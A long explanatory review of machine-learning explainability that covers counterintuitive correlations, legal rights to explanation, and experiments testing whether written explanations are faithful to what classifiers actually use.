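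The wolf classifier shows that a plausible story about a pattern can be weak evidence that the pattern is real. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had the snow behind it in the experiment and had to look it up. They conclude that the story would have sounded just as plausible with the snow behind the other animal. People who rely on intuition can accept a false pattern that fits their beliefs as easily as they reject a true one that doesn't.

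When no one can explain a relationship that a model has found, people rely on a default assumption about whether to accept it. In the pneumonia and wolf examples, researchers looked for obvious errors, which in effect means accepting strange relationships that aren't obviously wrong. Some legal scholars prefer the opposite default. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that uses musical taste, which is correlated with both job performance and membership in a legally protected group. If the employer can't explain why taste is linked to performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is really detecting group membership. Selbst and Barocas object that an unknown third characteristic could influence both taste and performance.

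Neither default involves examining the strange relationship. This is a serious gap because a major reason for using machine learning is to find relationships that people would have missed.

### Asking how the model was made

Selbst and Barocas propose looking outside the model, at how it was developed. Developers choose what to predict, which data to collect, which features to include and what to do with the output, all under constraints such as cost. If developers had to document these choices and the alternatives they rejected, a court or regulator could judge the choices even when the model's rules are not intuitive.

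Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with an invented lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data that reliably predict default for no apparent reason, and it rejects Black applicants disproportionately often. An engineer asked to explain the link can only point to the correlation in the data, and under the stricter default rule the lender loses. With documentation, she might show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data and that including them reduced the racial disparity, or that more intuitive features would have worked as well but were too costly to measure. Selbst and Barocas claim only that a court should hear such answers, not that either must win.

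This seems right, but the engineer's records can justify using the data without explaining why someone's social media activity predicts whether they will repay a loan. The applicant would have a better reason to accept the decision, but just as much reason to find it strange. Selbst and Barocas themselves expect that intuition and documentation will both fail for some models.

The philosopher John Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that people judge human decisions from short accounts of beliefs and goals, without brain scans, and that machines doing the same jobs should be held to the same standard. In his view, an explanation is usually enough if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour well. If a parole model treats a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, one sentence saying so is enough to contest the score.

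This is persuasive when a reason is plainly good or plainly bad. But the predictive requirement needs to be strict, because the false muzzle explanation from the first section would easily beat chance on ordinary photographs. Zerilli asks for accuracy well above chance, and no worse than that of the reasons people give for their own decisions. He also makes an exception for correlations that contradict intuition and that existing knowledge can't explain. In those cases, even a fairly rich explanation may give a reviewer too little information to judge the decision, and he agrees that it would be rash to reject the system's findings for that reason. So he hardly disagrees with Selbst and Barocas about non-intuitive reasons.

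Kroll (2018) disagrees more sharply in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. He says it is a category error to claim that a system can't be understood, because someone built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough. He wants design records, testing and outside audits, and he rejects an individual right to explanation, which he thinks would neither help people understand decisions nor reveal unfairness between groups. In one of his examples, an audit of a score used in bail decisions found that the score wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, a pattern that no explanation of a single decision could show.

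Kroll supports the documentation remedy up to this point, but he would also use the review to reject some strange correlations. A credit model might well learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. He would reject it however strong the correlation, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could dress up to get a loan. This is a good argument about clothes, because everyone can see both the likely cause of the correlation and the way to cheat. It helps less with the skin cancer case, where nobody knows whether there is a causal mechanism.

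According to Kroll, the main practical weakness of documentation is that the people who need design records for a review generally can't get them, even though the records nearly always exist in some form. He adds that badly documented development is remarkably common, even for systems that significantly affect people.

### Four sources of trouble

A reason can confuse people because of the world, the data, the language or the summary. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

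The first possibility is that the correlation is real and nobody expected it. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The company's chief analytics officer suggested that installing a browser is the mark of an informed consumer. That may be true, but he had no evidence beyond the correlation he was trying to explain. A better explanation would give the size of the correlation and where it has held up, and would state that the cause is unknown. Language models that write explanations are likely to invent something plausible instead, as GPT-4 did when it turned a gusher of water into lava.

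An artefact of the data can look exactly like a real correlation from inside the model. The asthma link matched the records, in which asthma patients did do better. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who can go home, because asthma patients sent home would lose the care that produced those good outcomes. No attribution score or neuron description shows that the care was responsible. A text explanation could include this only if someone had investigated how the records came about. It might then read, "Asthma lowers the predicted risk, probably because these patients received faster treatment." The "delayed payments" that counted in a loan applicant's favour might be another artefact or a real correlation, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

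People have no word for some patterns. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had never thought of. If so, any explanation of the move in existing Go terms would probably have described the nearest familiar idea instead.

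Finally, the rule may be comprehensible while the short version of it misleads. Selbst and Barocas quote the points that a real credit scoring system of around 1980 gave for time at the current address:

| Time at current address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again, for the first time |

Suppose the lender refuses someone who has lived at the same address for a year and gives "length of residence" as the reason. The applicant will conclude that staying there will help, but after another year the score will have dropped from 30 points to 27. Printing the whole table for every factor would overwhelm people. A written explanation could instead describe the part of the rule closest to the applicant's situation and warn that another year at the address would lower the score.

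A summary can also mislead by citing a factor the model didn't use. Zerilli imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in most datasets. A summary that cited race might predict the model's scores accurately, even though race was not an input. Zerilli still finds such a summary valuable because it would point to a real social pattern. It may be valuable to a regulator, but a prisoner who wants to correct an error in the record needs to know that the model used criminal history.

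### New words for patterns that have none

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for concepts that have no word yet. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between the two. A good new word would be general enough to use often, specific enough to be informative, and able to combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

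New words might also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. Researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write something like sentiment with a subscript *M*, for machine, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

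Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words at enough length, but think such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use in practice. They also think that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, while others expect it to close by itself as models improve.

Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts new to human players from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a name alone doesn't bring understanding, and that the learner has to be able to grasp the new concept. The grandmasters had spent their lives on chess, whereas a loan applicant who reads in a letter that the application was low in some newly named quality has no comparable background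 and only that letter to learn from.

In a later experiment, described in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. They froze the model's weights and trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word. Each training example was a question ending in "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by an answer that had a chosen property, such as being one sentence long. They then asked the model what the word meant.

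To check the model's reply, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

score = (*x* − normal) / (training examples − normal)

where *x* is the measured amount of the property, such as the number of sentences.

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
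|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model wrote the descriptions from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, and they often worked nearly as well as the words themselves. But a description can work without saying what the word means. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, and it called for things like a confused tone, a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters, but did not include being incorrect.

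In an informal trial, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These words could make explanations misleading, because a human reader would misunderstand "lack" even though it is an ordinary English word and does affect the model's behaviour.

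The experiment doesn't yet support the main hope behind new vocabulary. People had defined all seven properties in the table in advance, so none was a concept that only machines have. A further test came closer, using a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% when it saw a few examples instead. This shows that a model can learn to use the word, but no human readers took part, and nobody has shown that a person could learn what it means.

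### What the law requires

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. As Selbst and Barocas describe the rules, a lender must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the act, adds that the statement must indicate the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, just as "because of the overall look of the image" would be too vague to explain an image classification.

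The official interpretation of Regulation B also requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A text generator that has only learned to imitate human explanations can't guarantee this.

The rules require a lender to give the actual reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. According to the same interpretation, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". This is defensible, since a lender who had to supply a sensible connection would be tempted to make one up. But an applicant can therefore learn nothing from a reason that is true, specific and legally adequate.

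The notices also leave out a lot. The Federal Reserve Board advised that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. This is sound advice about readers, but it doesn't suit models with many interacting inputs well. If a system adds up points, a lender could truthfully give every factor as a principal reason for refusing someone who falls one point short. Because the notice covers only reasons for the refusal, the "delayed payments" would never have appeared in it.

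One purpose of the notices was to prevent discrimination, and Selbst and Barocas think the notices do this badly. An applicant can't tell from a single refusal how often the lender refuses other groups. A lender could even use a feature because it is a proxy for race and still cite that feature truthfully in the notice. Regulators have partly relied on intuition instead. Guidance quoted in the article recommends that each feature have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, and most credit models already use features with an obvious link to default, such as past payments.

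In the EU, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. Selbst and Barocas read this as requiring a description of how the system makes decisions, not just the facts that mattered in one case, but in 2018 scholars still disagreed about whether it amounted to a right to explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment (C-203/22). It held that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

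An explanation can clearly describe a principle that still makes no sense to anyone. For this problem, Article 35 may be the more relevant part of the GDPR. It requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, which is close to the documentation that Selbst and Barocas want. These assessments are private, although official guidance encourages organisations to publish summaries, so the applicant who was given the baffling reason will not usually see one.

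## Experiments on patterns that classifiers use and people do not recognise

Researchers have found real classifiers that respond to patterns people can't see or can't make sense of. A pattern can be enough to produce a label even if it isn't the reason for the classifier's ordinary decisions, and a network can extract information from an image that it doesn't use in its usual task. A truthful written explanation could therefore claim only as much as the experiment supports.

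### Images with labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such alterations work because they change patterns that really do predict the category. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. In a task with two labels *y*, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

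E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary makes the most harmful small change *δ* to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but does not meet the second condition. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not the feature is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. For each training image, say of a dog, they chose another category, such as "cat". They made tiny changes to the image until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", then added it to a new training set with that label. To people, it was still a picture of a dog with the wrong label. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

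In one version, the researchers chose each picture's new label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled as a cat. A network trained on the second version would label ordinary dogs as cats if it had learned what people see in the pictures.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal images from a restricted ImageNet |
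|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The results with random labels may be due in small part to visible features, because the alterations can slightly strengthen those too. The results with the fixed rule are harder to attribute to visible features, which consistently suggest the wrong answer in that experiment.

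Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works like this, since another researcher has constructed some from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether non-robust features are real, useful features at all. This dispute matters less for explanations than it seems to, because the standard classifier changed its answer when the researchers altered these patterns. However, the experiment doesn't measure how much the patterns contribute to decisions about ordinary photographs.

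A truthful explanation might say, "Cat, partly because of faint differences between pixels across the whole picture." No reader could find those differences or use them to predict the next label. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as classifiers rely on such features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. This is too strong if faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation that mentions ears and tails could still describe part of what the classifier uses, though it would leave out pixel differences that can reverse the decision.

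### Deleting words until "did" is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened inputs instead of altering them. They defined the importance of a word *x*ᵢ as the amount of confidence the classifier loses in its label *y* when the word is missing:

importance(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without *x*ᵢ)

Input reduction deletes the least important word from an input, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same. One would expect the words that matter to be left at the end.

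One of their tasks, which the e-SNLI explanations also cover, was to decide how a hypothesis relates to a premise. In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis describes two men dancing there. The classifier answered "contradiction" with 0.98 confidence. After input reduction cut the hypothesis to the single word "dancing", the classifier still answered "contradiction", with 0.71 confidence, even though the premise also mentions dancing. In a question-answering task, input reduction cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

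When crowd workers saw only the fragments, their accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76% to 28%, and their score on the questions fell from 81 to 32. Their accuracy on contradictions fell only from 76% to 61%, so some of those fragments must still have contained a clue. A leftover "sleeping", for example, would suggest a contradiction to people as well.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence in neural networks, rather than to the more obvious explanation that the classifier had relied on "dancing" or "did" all along. They argue that training never teaches networks to be unsure about fragments, so a network's confidence in a fragment means little. To reduce this overconfidence, they trained the networks further, rewarding them for being uncertain about reduced inputs. The average reduced hypothesis grew from 1.5 words to 2.2, while accuracy on the premise–hypothesis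 task barely changed, from 85.71% to 85.72%, so the original accuracy evidently didn't depend on confidence in the shortest fragments.

The experiment therefore supports a statement such as "The classifier gives the same answer when *dancing* is the only word left in the hypothesis", but not the broader explanation "Contradiction, because the hypothesis contains the word *dancing*."

Feng and colleagues also found that importance scores can change abruptly. In one question, deleting a single low-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. An explanation that lists the most important words may therefore be accurate for one input and wrong for a slightly shorter one.

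### A twentieth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used a similar method on images. They looked for a sufficient input subset, the smallest set of pixels *S* that keeps the classifier's confidence in its category *c* above a threshold *τ* when all the other pixels are masked:

*f*꜀(*x*_S) ≥ *τ*

They also masked each CIFAR-10 picture one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the classifier's confidence least, until only 5% remained, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels. The network ResNet18 classified these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for whole pictures. With a random 5% of pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify the chosen remnants of 100 pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy.

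Overconfidence could also explain this result, so Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the remnants. These networks reached 95.0% accuracy on the remnants of test pictures, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. The researchers conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns that also hold for new pictures from the same collection.

However, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the category. The original network's confidence determined which pixels stayed, in both the training and test pictures. If the method tends to keep pixels along the bottom edge for ships, a new network can learn to recognise ships from the positions alone. Carter and colleagues based the selection on the network's predicted category instead of the true one, but that prediction is right about 95% of the time. The 95.0% figure therefore probably overstates how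 much the pixels reveal by themselves. The result for random pixels doesn't have this problem and is still about five times better than guessing.

Different networks also rely on different pixels. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from another random starting point, was only 25.8% accurate on the pixel subsets selected for the first. An explanation that is true of one network could therefore be false of another with the same design and nearly the same accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial changes often work on several networks, but changes spread over a whole picture are a different kind of pattern from a selection of 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues also found nonsensical subsets for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, so robust training alone doesn't guarantee sensible reasons.

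To classify the larger photographs of ImageNet with at least 90% confidence, an Inception network needed an average of 9% of the pixels. Some of these pixel subsets are easy to put into words. In one photograph of a pizza, the pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, so the explanation could be "Pizza, because of the shape of the plate and the table behind it." In a photograph of a traffic light, however, the pixels were in the sky, and "because of the sky" wouldn't tell anyone which skies lead to that classification.

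A truthful written explanation of how a classifier labelled a CIFAR-10 picture could do little more than list the positions and colours of 51 pixels. It should add that other sets of pixels might have been enough, because two search methods found different sufficient subsets. Carter and colleagues say that when a classifier relies on such patterns, a faithful method should output them even though they look like nonsense. They warn that methods designed to match human expectations may convince people that the classifier works as intended.

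### Recorded race in medical images

Radiologists widely assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an x-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When networks were tested on chest x-rays from a dataset they had not been trained on, the AUC for Black patients was 0.96 to 0.98. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

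The researchers then tried to find the cue. They first tested whether characteristics that differ between groups could predict race by themselves:

- body-mass index reached an AUC of 0.55
- breast density and age together reached 0.61
- diagnoses reached 0.61 at most
- age, sex, disease and body build combined reached 0.65

None of these performed nearly as well as the networks. The researchers also clipped the brightest parts of the x-rays to remove information about bone density, and the AUC was still 0.96 on one dataset and 0.94 on another. The networks still performed well when the researchers filtered out so much coarse detail that the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the image was an x-ray. Removing any one of nine patches from the image made little difference, and the networks usually did almost as well with a single patch as with the whole image.

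Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the result. The most specific reason they could truthfully give is something like "because of information that is present in most parts of the image, in both coarse and fine detail, and that we have not identified." This rules out explanations that rely on a single part of the image or only on fine detail. A text generator trained on human explanations would be more likely to mention bone density, because people already know that it differs on average between these groups.

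A network trained on data in which the groups had the same distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that the search for the patterns that classifiers use isn't finished. A smaller training set might explain the drop, but signs of disease could also contribute more than the recorded diagnoses suggest.

Other results are mixed. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest x-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues think may be due to its reuse of a network trained on other data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race poorly, and the race predictions did not carry over well to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known differences between the groups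 of patients. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. The ability to predict race seems to depend on the type of data, and networks that predict it from x-rays may not use the same information as those that predict it from vital signs.

All of these networks were trained to predict race, so the experiments show that the information is available to a network, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that medical systems appear to use it, because earlier research found that their accuracy differs between racial groups. The concern is reasonable, but those differences could have other causes, and an explanation of a diagnosis should not cite race on this evidence alone.

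### Asthma and a heart rate of zero

The pneumonia model that linked asthma to lower risk is a very different case, because its strange reason can be stated in a few words. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers discovered the pattern in the 1990s. Neural networks predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than any other method in the project, but a less accurate method learned if-then rules, including "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)". The pattern arose because patients with asthma were treated faster, usually by going straight to intensive care.

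Nobody found the asthma rule by inspecting the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks "certainly" had too, while Caruana (2017) says "probably" in a set of slides. The inference is reasonable, since the pattern was in the data and logistic regression also learned it. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma problem, but they rejected the neural networks for use on patients, mainly because the networks might contain other dangerous patterns that no one had found.

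Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues took one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, and used 9,847 of them to train a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate function of each measurement and a few functions of pairs:

log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

People can plot each function and see what it contributes. The model learned the asthma pattern again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

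The plot for heart rate is even stranger, because 91% of the records have a heart rate of 0 and none has a rate between 40 and 120, which includes the whole normal range. The records use 0 when the heart rate was normal or not measured. A text such as "Low risk, because the patient's heart rate is 0" would be faithful to the classifier but would sound absurd unless another sentence explained this coding.

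These reasons were easy to put into words because, unlike the 51 pixels, inputs such as "asthma" and "heart rate" were things people had already named and chosen to record. But the asthma reason makes sense only to a reader who knows how patients with asthma had been treated.

A full explanation also depends on how people use the prediction. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model correct for health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under existing care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true of the model in both settings, but a doctor would have to read it as "lowers the risk if the patient receives intensive treatment."

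### Descriptions made of random words

Some image classifiers seem to come with reasons built in. CLIP, a model that turns both images and texts into vectors, can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with that of "A photo of a waffle" and of every other category name. Researchers found that it became more accurate when the language model GPT-3 supplied descriptions, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape." The score of category *c* is the average similarity between the image and all the texts *d* in the category's set *D*꜀:

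score(*c*) = (1 / |*D*꜀|) Σ similarity(image, *d*)

The best-matching description may not be the reason for the label. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested where the gain in accuracy came from by replacing GPT-3's descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". They also swapped GPT-3's lists of descriptions between categories.

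| Text added to the category name | Average accuracy on eight datasets | Accuracy on 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34% | 51.28% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% | 52.47% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 52.38% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of other categories | 55.03% | 52.52% |

Random text improved accuracy as much as sensible descriptions did. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of the text, which gives a more reliable vector for the category. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description instead of the average. If that description had identified the category, it should have done well by itself.

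The descriptions did affect CLIP's predictions. On average, the wrong ones lowered accuracy below the level for plain names, with the largest drops on satellite images and photographs of textures. GPT-3's descriptions also changed more individual predictions than random words did, both for better and for worse. But on birds, descriptions of the wrong species worked as well as descriptions of the right one. If this system labelled a photograph "western grebe" and gave the bird's red eye as the reason, its accuracy would not be evidence that the red eye had affected the label.

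A more accurate explanation for many of these decisions would probably be "because the image matches the name *western grebe*". Before presenting a description as a reason, one could replace it with random words of about the same length and see whether the label changes. If it doesn't, the description's meaning wasn't needed for that decision.

Adding a broader concept, such as "food" or "breed", to the plain names helped more. It raised average accuracy to 58.96%, partly by clarifying ambiguous names such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. Swapping these concepts between datasets usually reduced accuracy, which suggests that their meaning mattered. Birds were again the exception, as "land use" gave slightly higher accuracy (52.62%) than "bird" (52.23%).

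### Proposing a sentence and checking it

In most of these experiments, the researchers either planned what to look for or came across a strange pattern and then tried to interpret it. Another approach is to have a language model suggest patterns and keep only those that stand up to a check on further data. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) starts from two collections of texts, *D*₀ and *D*₁, and looks for a sentence *s* that is true of texts in *D*₁ more often than of texts in *D*₀. One can write the quantity to maximise as

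share of *D*₁ for which *s* is true − share of *D*₀ for which *s* is true

GPT-3 reads samples from both collections and proposes candidate sentences. A separate step then checks them against texts that GPT-3 did not see when proposing them. To study a classifier, one could put the texts it labels "negative" into one collection and those it labels "positive" into the other. The 2022 paper also suggests using the method to find which inputs activate a neuron.

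The check is valuable because it passes any sentence that separates the two collections, even an odd one such as "contains the word *Posting*", and fails any that doesn't, however sensible it looks. Training on human explanations, by contrast, penalises strange reasons even when they are true.

The check also exposes some unclear sentences. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), which builds on the same method, points out that one can't check whether a single text "is more likely to include slang". A sentence has to describe one text at a time to be checkable, as in "includes slang".

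The proposal step is the main limit on what the method can find. In the 2023 version, GPT-3's input includes at most 25 texts from each collection, with no more than 256 tokens of each. If a pattern occurs in 2% of the texts, a random sample of 25 would contain two or more examples only about 9% of the time, and GPT-3 would be unlikely to identify the pattern from a single example. The system therefore picks the samples from the 5% of texts that best represent the difference between the collections. This helps with rare patterns if they are part of what makes those texts stand out.

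The method could plausibly find patterns that are easy to state but that nobody had thought of, such as a heart rate of 0 or rulers in photographs of suspected cancers (another cue that Carter and colleagues mention). It is much less likely to find the faint pixel patterns of Ilyas and colleagues or whatever reveals recorded race in an x-ray, because the language model has to detect the pattern in the samples and describe it in words, and the checker has to detect it in new examples.

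A sentence that passes the check may not describe what the classifier uses. For the wolf classifier, "shows a wolf" would do as well on the check as "has snow in the background" unless the collections included some huskies on snow or wolves without snow.

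## Experiments that test the text against the classifier's behaviour

Most of the experiments in the previous section showed what a classifier responds to, but did not involve a written explanation. To test an explanation, researchers work out what it implies about another input and then run the classifier on that input. If snow is the reason for "Wolf", for example, removing the snow should change the label. The test that switched off neurons in an image classifier used the same idea, but most of this work concerns language models that classify texts and explain their own decisions. With these models, a program can easily edit the text and search the explanation for a word.

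### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for words that change a classifier's label when inserted into its input. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of the new label should mention the word that caused the change.

In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The classifier answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the suit's colour.

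To find such words, the researchers trained a second language model as an editor, which learned to fill in hidden words given the complete input's label. In the test, they gave it a different label so that it would propose words to suit that one. They tried four of its candidates at each of four positions, and did the same with random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines both kinds of insertion, and the ranges cover four ways of arranging the classifier and the text generator.

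| Task | Inputs where an insertion changed the label | Of those, inputs where the text omitted the insertion | Omissions as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column counts an input if any of up to 32 attempts produced an omission, so more attempts would have raised the figure. It does not measure the share of explanations that are false. The test also covers only explanations of altered inputs, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the results as an overall estimate.

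An inserted word can also change the label indirectly, by making the classifier rely on other words that were already there. The researchers think this is rare, and that the explanation should mention the inserted word even then. The second claim is debatable, because if "blue" had made the classifier rely more on "tall", an explanation about height would be incomplete but not wrong.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. An explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass, because it would contain the inserted word. The test can't detect a cue that is already present in ordinary inputs and that the editor never proposes.

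### Rebuilding the input from the reason

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the stated reason is enough to produce the label. In one pair, the premise describes many people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into work. The classifier predicted "neutral", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. The classifier now predicted "entailment", which contradicts its explanation.

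This only works when an explanation has a suitable form. In e-SNLI, many explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", and the researchers could rebuild 39% to 45% of the inputs. The label changed for about 17% to 24% of the rebuilt inputs, or 7.7% to 9.7% of all test inputs, according to the paper's table (the text gives "up to 14%" of all test inputs). On ComVE, where they could rebuild every input, the label changed for 23% to 40%.

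A changed label could mean that the explanation was false, or that the classifier handles short, artificial sentences differently from ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues used single-word inputs to show how unreliable a network's predictions on unusual text can be. An unchanged label shows only that the stated reason would have been enough to produce that label. The classifier may still have used something else in the original input.

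The four arrangements scored similarly on both tests, with no consistent ranking. Networks that wrote the explanation without first receiving the label did slightly worse in most cases. This is evidence against the hope that an explanation is more faithful when it is written before the decision.

### Searching for contradictions

Two explanations that contradict each other can look suspicious even when no one knows the real reason for either decision. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that explains one answer with "Because there is a dog in the image" and another, about the same image, with "Because there is no dog in the image." The paper's method takes a complete sentence that contradicts an earlier explanation and searches for an input that makes the system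 generate it. This search found a significant number of contradictions in a network trained on e-SNLI.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that develops the same method, points out that the two explanations can contradict each other and still both be faithful to a defective process. The classifier itself may be inconsistent, treating the picture as containing a dog when it answers one question and as containing none when it answers the other.

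Consistency among explanations is even weaker evidence that they are accurate. If a classifier labels images "Wolf" because of snow in the background, a generator that always cites the animal's long muzzle would give consistent explanations that are all wrong.

### Comparing what influences the label and the text

If the same network produces a label and an explanation, researchers can measure which parts of the input influenced each. In 2020, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith proposed measuring the association between labels and free-text explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank's more recent measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which estimate a word's contribution by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the other words. CC-SHAP computes one list of contributions to the label and one to the explanation, then takes their cosine similarity. The result is 1 when the two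 lists have the same proportions and −1 when they are exact opposites.

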